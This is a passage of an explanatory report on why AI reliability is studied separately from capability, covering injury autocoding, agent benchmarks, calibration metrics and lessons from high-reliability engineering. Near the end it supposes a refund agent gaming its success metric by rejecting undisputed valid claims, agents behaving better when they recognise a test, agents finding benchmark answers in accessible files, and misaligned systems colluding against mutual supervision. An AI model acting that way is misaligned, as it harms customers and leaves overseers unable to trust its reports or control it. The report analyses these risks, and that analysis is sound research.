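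The second fall came in 2023, when BLS adopted a new classification of injuries. Some old examples didn't match any single new category, so the converted training data contained known flaws. The share of nature-of-injury codes assigned automatically dropped from 95% to 72%, while the share for occupation codes, which use a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. BLS left doubtful codes to staff to keep them out of the statistics. With 200,000 descriptions and six codes each, staff would have had to assign about 228,000 codes instead of 96,000.

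### Accuracy against human coders

BLS's *Note to Reviewer*, which proposes a study of the agency's coding staff, describes automatic codes as "just as accurate as trained human coders, and sometimes even more so". It bases this on research from 2014, when the program was still a simple model. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* estimates that the later neural network makes 39% fewer errors than the manual process. If staff got 20% of codes wrong, for example, the network would get about 12% wrong.

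Such a comparison needs independent experts to decide the right codes, because if testers treated the original human code as correct, the program could never appear more accurate than the staff. The threshold also leaves staff with the hardest descriptions, so their error rate may be higher than when they coded everything. The bureau considered showing staff the program's suggestions, and proposed the study to find out whether this would make them more accurate. Automation bias could make them less accurate when a suggestion is wrong.

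A program that classifies accident reports with high average accuracy can still produce bad statistics about rare accidents. Suppose 200 of 200,000 reports describe an unusual kind of accident, and the program finds them all but also wrongly assigns 0.1% of the other reports to that category. It is right about the category 99.9% of the time, but the published count will be about twice the true number. Random mistakes in large categories partly cancel out, but a mistake the program makes every time does not.

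Replacing the program can also create false trends. If a new model classifies more doubtful cases as falls, the statistics will show a rise in falls that never happened. Running both versions on the same reports would reveal the difference. The original descriptions remain available, so the bureau can code them again and correct the figures, but people may already have acted on the uncorrected ones. To find mistakes the program made with high confidence, experts have to recheck a random sample of reports, plus extra cases from the rare categories.

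### The three kinds of work compared

| | Code changes | Legal citations | Injury records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Tests, gradual release and automatic reversal | Database look-up, then a lawyer reads the passage | Automatic codes above a confidence threshold |
| What it misses | Faults that no measurement picks up, and lost data | Relevant cases that the brief leaves out | Confident mistakes, especially in rare categories |
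| What people still do | Approve deletions and changes to the safeguards | Judge the argument and sign the filing | Code doubtful and new kinds of case, and recheck a sample |

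## Why reliability is studied separately from capability

If AI systems became reliable simply by becoming more capable, a company could skip much of the work described so far and wait for a better model. Whether waiting would work depends partly on how reliability has changed as models have improved.

### Fifteen models over two years

The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Each model ran every task five times under normal conditions, and the team also tested it with reworded instructions,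 changed formats and faulty tools.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only a little over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

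Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common breach. Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording an instruction could make them fail, especially on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can send an agent on a different search. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at recognising their own failures, and some were worse.

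The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the same 15 models, so it doesn't cover later ones such as GPT-6 Astra. It describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It also explains two corrections. An earlier formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they could open or on websites that host the test. The general trend remained after both corrections.

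The study has other limits. It used one harness for each test, and another might have produced different results. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules. The airline test had only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of the success rate, and small differences between models on that test mean little.

### How closely the score follows accuracy

Accuracy on the dashboard's leaderboard ranges from 17% to 80%. Its figures for the 15 agents give the following correlations:

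| Part of the score | Lowest and highest agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Predictability | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.92 |

More accurate agents have higher overall reliability scores, mainly because they score higher on predictability. Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the least and the most accurate agent. The study measures it as one minus the Brier score, so it usually rises when an agent gets more tasks right, even if the agent's confidence is no more informative. For example, an agent that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.76, while one that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.84. Neither agent's stated confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

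The most accurate agent on the leaderboard assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. A company that wanted to escalate this agent's doubtful cases would gain almost nothing from asking how confident it was.

Consistency follows accuracy less closely, partly because an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome and the most accurate 0.85. If C is this score, the formula for consistency implies that, for two attempts at each task,

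pass@2 − pass^2 = (1 − C)/2.

The gap between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in two attempts and the share it completes both times is 10 percentage points for the least accurate agent and 7.5 for the most accurate. But the share completed both times rises from about 12% to 76%, so customers would find the most accurate agent far more dependable, even though its results vary almost as much between attempts. The claim that reliability lags behind capability is therefore true of variation between attempts, but it doesn't mean that better models fail their users just as often.

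### Tests of newer models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 newer models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three variants of each question and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they had an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 answers right.

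That is better than it sounds, because the chance would have been only 52% to 72% if errors had been independent. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain questions, most of which involved images. The team also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes models look less reliable than they would on a random selection of simple questions. Four people also answered the original version of each question, and all four were right on only 63% of them, even after the team had removed the questions that two or more people got wrong.

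Better models were much more reliable on this test. The gap between the chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right and the chance of getting all 16 right ranged from 80 percentage points to less than eight.

Everyday complications can make AI agents much less reliable. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four complications to simulated office and household tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to set a password the user has chosen, and a friend emails to suggest a different one. The other three were instructions hidden in a record, text suggesting that the agent change something in an unrelated app, and an error message that didn't show whether an action had gone through. With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

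Lia and Dipta conclude that the strongest models lose the most, which is true in percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate, for example, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. But Fable 5.1 kept 58% of its normal success rate, while the models as a group kept 45%, so it was more robust than average by the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for robustness.

Capability helped with some complications more than others. The unclear error message caused the most failures among weaker models, which failed 34% of the tasks they had previously completed. Requests from people other than the user caused the most failures in the strongest group, which failed 55% of the tasks it had previously completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the normal tasks on a single attempt, but only 44% of the complicated ones even when the best of four attempts counted.

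Model rankings can also change with task length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that ten models ranked in a substantially different order on very long tasks than on short ones. A company therefore can't assume that the best model on a short test will be the best for its longer work.

### The argument for waiting

METR's time horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects this to hold at higher success rates. If it does, dependable automation would lag behind what models can sometimes do but advance at the same pace.

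Under the constant-hazard curve, an agent's failure rate on a short task of fixed length roughly halves each time the agent's horizon doubles. Raising its success rate from 90% to 99.9% would therefore take about 6.7 doublings, or a little over three years if the horizon doubled every six months. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it would take more than five years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so their similar trends show mainly that the curve's slope hasn't changed much. They are weak evidence about rare failures.

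The Princeton team of Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accepts that its view may be wrong. In *New Paper*, they point out that a straight line through the reliability scores in an earlier version of the study would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The constant-hazard curve also implies that these two steps are about equally hard, so the disagreement with METR is mostly about how long each step takes.

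A more basic objection is that a system that never makes mistakes would need no separate reliability work, because it would automatically be consistent and could always state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but say this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They also expect models to continue to fall short, because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

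That reply is weaker for a single application. Refund requests don't get harder every time a new model comes out, so a shop's agent could approach perfect accuracy while models still struggle on the latest tests. As the agent's accuracy rises, inconsistency matters less. With 90% average accuracy, the chance of eight successes in a row can be as low as 43%. With 99% accuracy it is at least 92%, and with 99.9% it is at least 99.2%.

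But high accuracy doesn't limit the harm from the remaining errors, and it applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. For unattended, high-stakes work, the Princeton team estimates that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. The team doubts that language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

Evidence from image recognition supports both targeted work on reliability and starting from a better model. Research summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 500 models on measures such as accuracy on slightly different images, calibration and resistance to deliberate tampering. Most changes to training improved only one measure. But starting from a model already trained on a large, general collection of data improved several at once and raised the combined reliability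 score by more than 10%.

### Why the work remains separate in practice

Even if better models eventually make fewer errors, much of the work in this field concerns things that a model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, doesn't know. A shop has to work out for itself how much a wrong refund costs, which customers need to speak to a person and what the payment software should reject, and it has to keep those decisions up to date. Similarly, PocketOS's access token would have been just as broad with a better model.

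Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Much of what people know about their work has never been written down. Experienced staff may know which suppliers always send late invoices or when a manager will make an exception. An AI system may have to learn this separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Privacy rules can also stop companies from sharing the records it would learn from.

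In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept the "bitter lesson" for AI research but not for building products. The lesson is that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods based on human expertise. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but the surrounding systems still contain around a million lines of code. *Measuring Agents in Production* similarly found that teams improved reliability more through system design than through better models.

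Researchers and companies also define success differently. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, so a model that finds it once in a thousand attempts is very useful if a proof checker can identify it. A shop that handles a thousand refunds needs all of them to be right. A change that helps the shop can therefore hurt the mathematician. Rabanser and colleagues note that training a model to behave more consistently may make it explore less and discover fewer new solutions. They suggest letting agents explore during development and then follow a consistent plan once deployed.

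This division of labour can change. Developers used to write special programs for translation, but a general language model can now do most of it. If models learn to recognise their own errors or to pick up a company's procedures from a few examples, they will take over work that companies now do themselves.

### Whether reliability limits the speed of automation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the work of making AI systems reliable slows their spread, because systems often have to learn from real use, where errors can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes harmed no one. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and updating the software, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

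They also argue that developers often can't foresee how a complex system will fail. A program from the medical software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, very accurately, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. A trial in hospitals revealed the mistake, which more computing power wouldn't have done.

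Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, debated this view in April 2025. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made three main objections:

- **A few missing abilities may explain the gap.** Agents may be unreliable mainly because they are bad at noticing their own errors and learning from little data. Once those abilities reach human level, developers may not need to remove errors slowly, one application at a time.
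- **Simulated practice may transfer to real work.** After millions of attempts at video games and other cheap tasks, a model might need only 10,000 examples of legal work instead of 10 million.
- **AI companies may not wait for wide adoption.** They could use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the rest of the world would see little change until much more powerful systems appeared.

Narayanan replied that a gap between capability and reliability doesn't logically have to take long to close, though he thought it probably would. He expected most learning to require real deployment, but said several kinds of evidence would change his mind, such as a practical skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, or a general assistant that could dependably book flights and send emails within a year or two. He also said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could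 make agents reliable enough.

Some later results support Cotra's first objection. MAKER, the system that solved a million-step puzzle, used extra computation to make a small model reliable without improving the model. However, its designers supplied the method, and the puzzle had clear answers. Error recovery alone can also greatly increase reliability. In the earlier 100-step example, repairing nine in ten errors raised the chance of success from 37% to 90%.

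Waymo's record fits Narayanan's view better. After deployment, the company had to keep correcting how its cars handled situations such as stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes. But driving is unusually dangerous to learn by trial and error. Writing software is safer to practise because an agent can fail thousands of times in a sandbox without harming anyone, so safety should limit the speed of learning much less.

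Cotra's third objection doesn't depend on how quickly most industries adopt AI. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to trust it, but an AI company can use an unreliable system internally if its researchers check the results. OpenAI used agents in October 2026 even though they completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

### Which safety problems capability solves

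In AI safety, the relation between reliability and capability also affects how researchers spend limited money and time. If a problem disappears as models improve, work on it may add little to what companies would have done anyway. Describing general improvements in AI as progress on safety is now called safetywashing.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for safety tests that could be misused in this way. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

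| Safety test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Coping with altered text | 0.66 |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests closely followed capability. For measures of confidence, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain that the average Brier score is the sum of two parts:

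Brier score = calibration error + average of q(1 − q),

where q is the actual success rate among answers with the same stated confidence. The second part shrinks when a model is nearly always right, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. They therefore advise against using it to compare the calibration of different models. This applies to the Princeton study as well, since the Brier score makes up a third of its overall reliability score.

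A separate calibration measure doesn't always avoid the problem. On the Princeton leaderboard, calibration has a 0.91 correlation with accuracy. An agent that always states very high confidence becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models don't solve and leave the rest to those who work on capability. By that standard, better discrimination would be a more useful goal for safety researchers than a better Brier score, because Rabanser and colleagues found that it hadn't improved dependably.

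A commenter objected that the correlations describe how past models were built. Newer models may do well on a safety test because their developers did more safety work, not because they're more capable. The choice of models can also change the result. adamk agreed that a correlation doesn't prove causation but called it a practical starting point. A high correlation doesn't show that the problem will be solved in time, since companies may already be using models that aren't reliable enough.

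### Whether more reliable systems are safer

The most direct argument that reliability work improves safety is that unreliable systems already hurt people. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Checking the chatbot's answer against the airline's own policy might have caught the error, whatever model the chatbot used.

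The same work also makes it easier to use AI in more places. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a year under human review, and 2% of the outcomes are wrong. Better safeguards cut the error rate to 1%, so the company removes the review and gives the agent 50,000 requests a year. The error rate halves, but the number of errors rises from 200 to 500. If staff would otherwise have handled the other 40,000 requests and got 2% wrong, the total would have been 1,000, so the change still prevented harm. If nobody would have handled them, the change added 300 errors in exchange for the extra service.

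Companies also have a commercial reason to fund reliability work, because each reduction in errors lets them automate more. A safety researcher with limited funds may therefore achieve more on problems that companies have less incentive to solve. Companies have less incentive when errors mainly harm other people, such as pedestrians, patients or customers who never discover a mistake. In those cases, independent testing and public incident reports may be more useful than another method for reducing a company's own losses.

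A reliable system can also have the wrong aim. Suppose a shop trains its refund agent to keep payouts low, and the agent learns to reject valid claims that customers are unlikely to dispute. It might reject these claims every time, however customers phrase their requests, and correctly predict that most won't complain. If the shop counts a case as successful when the customer doesn't object, the agent will score well on consistency, robustness and predictability, and making it more reliable would only make it reject valid claims more consistently.

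Reliability differs from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Rabanser and colleagues do not study alignment, and they warn that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent can still pursue the wrong goals. Some reliability methods help with both. For example, payment limits that stop a mistake also restrict an agent with the wrong goals. But sampling ordinary cases to estimate the error rate is less useful if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, because the estimate will be lower than the real rate.

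### Lessons from high-reliability engineering

Industrial companies have used reliability engineering to manage the risk of equipment failure since just after the Second World War, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) examines whether such methods could make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI, Byrnes means systems that could, for example, found and run a company without human help.

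Byrnes previously worked at an engineering company that built a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers couldn't test the finished sensor there, but it worked the first time. They knew exactly what it had to measure and what heat, radiation and vibration it would face. They understood how each component affected the whole, and compared detailed predictions with laboratory tests to find anything their models had left out.

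Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that AI developers should adopt similar practices and write detailed specifications with acceptable error rates. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for an AGI running a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a list in 1994 of the right decisions for every situation Amazon would face, and much of Amazon's value came from ideas that didn't exist yet. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't be enough either, because a clever system could find loopholes in it.

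Byrnes still believes AGI needs the same depth of understanding. Once such systems can gain lasting power over people, people may not get a second chance to correct them. Engineers would have to work on the systems' motives instead of a list of actions, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this yet.

One reader replied that engineers could make narrower parts very dependable, for example by ensuring that a single model response resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Safer parts would help even if they didn't solve every problem, just as better brakes prevent some road accidents but not all. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but almost never in cold rain. Language models might become that reliable in a specific situation, but people can still get them to break their rules in unusual situations.

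The disagreement matters less for the tasks that companies automate today. A shop can define what counts as a correct refund, restrict the agent to familiar requests and test it on those. It can also change the system after a mistake. These advantages shrink as tasks become more open-ended and their consequences harder to reverse.

Another reader suggested having many AI systems supervise one another, so that a few badly behaved ones couldn't do much damage. Engineers often build dependable systems from unreliable parts this way. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and might share bad aims too. Misaligned systems might also cooperate against the people who rely on them to watch each other, a problem Cotra raised in the debate with Narayanan.

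Others proposed controlling what engineers already understand, such as electricity and computing power. A switch that cuts power to a data centre is simple enough to test thoroughly, even if nobody can predict what the AI inside will do. Like a daily cap on refunds, the switch would work whatever caused the failure, but someone would have to notice the danger in time to use it.
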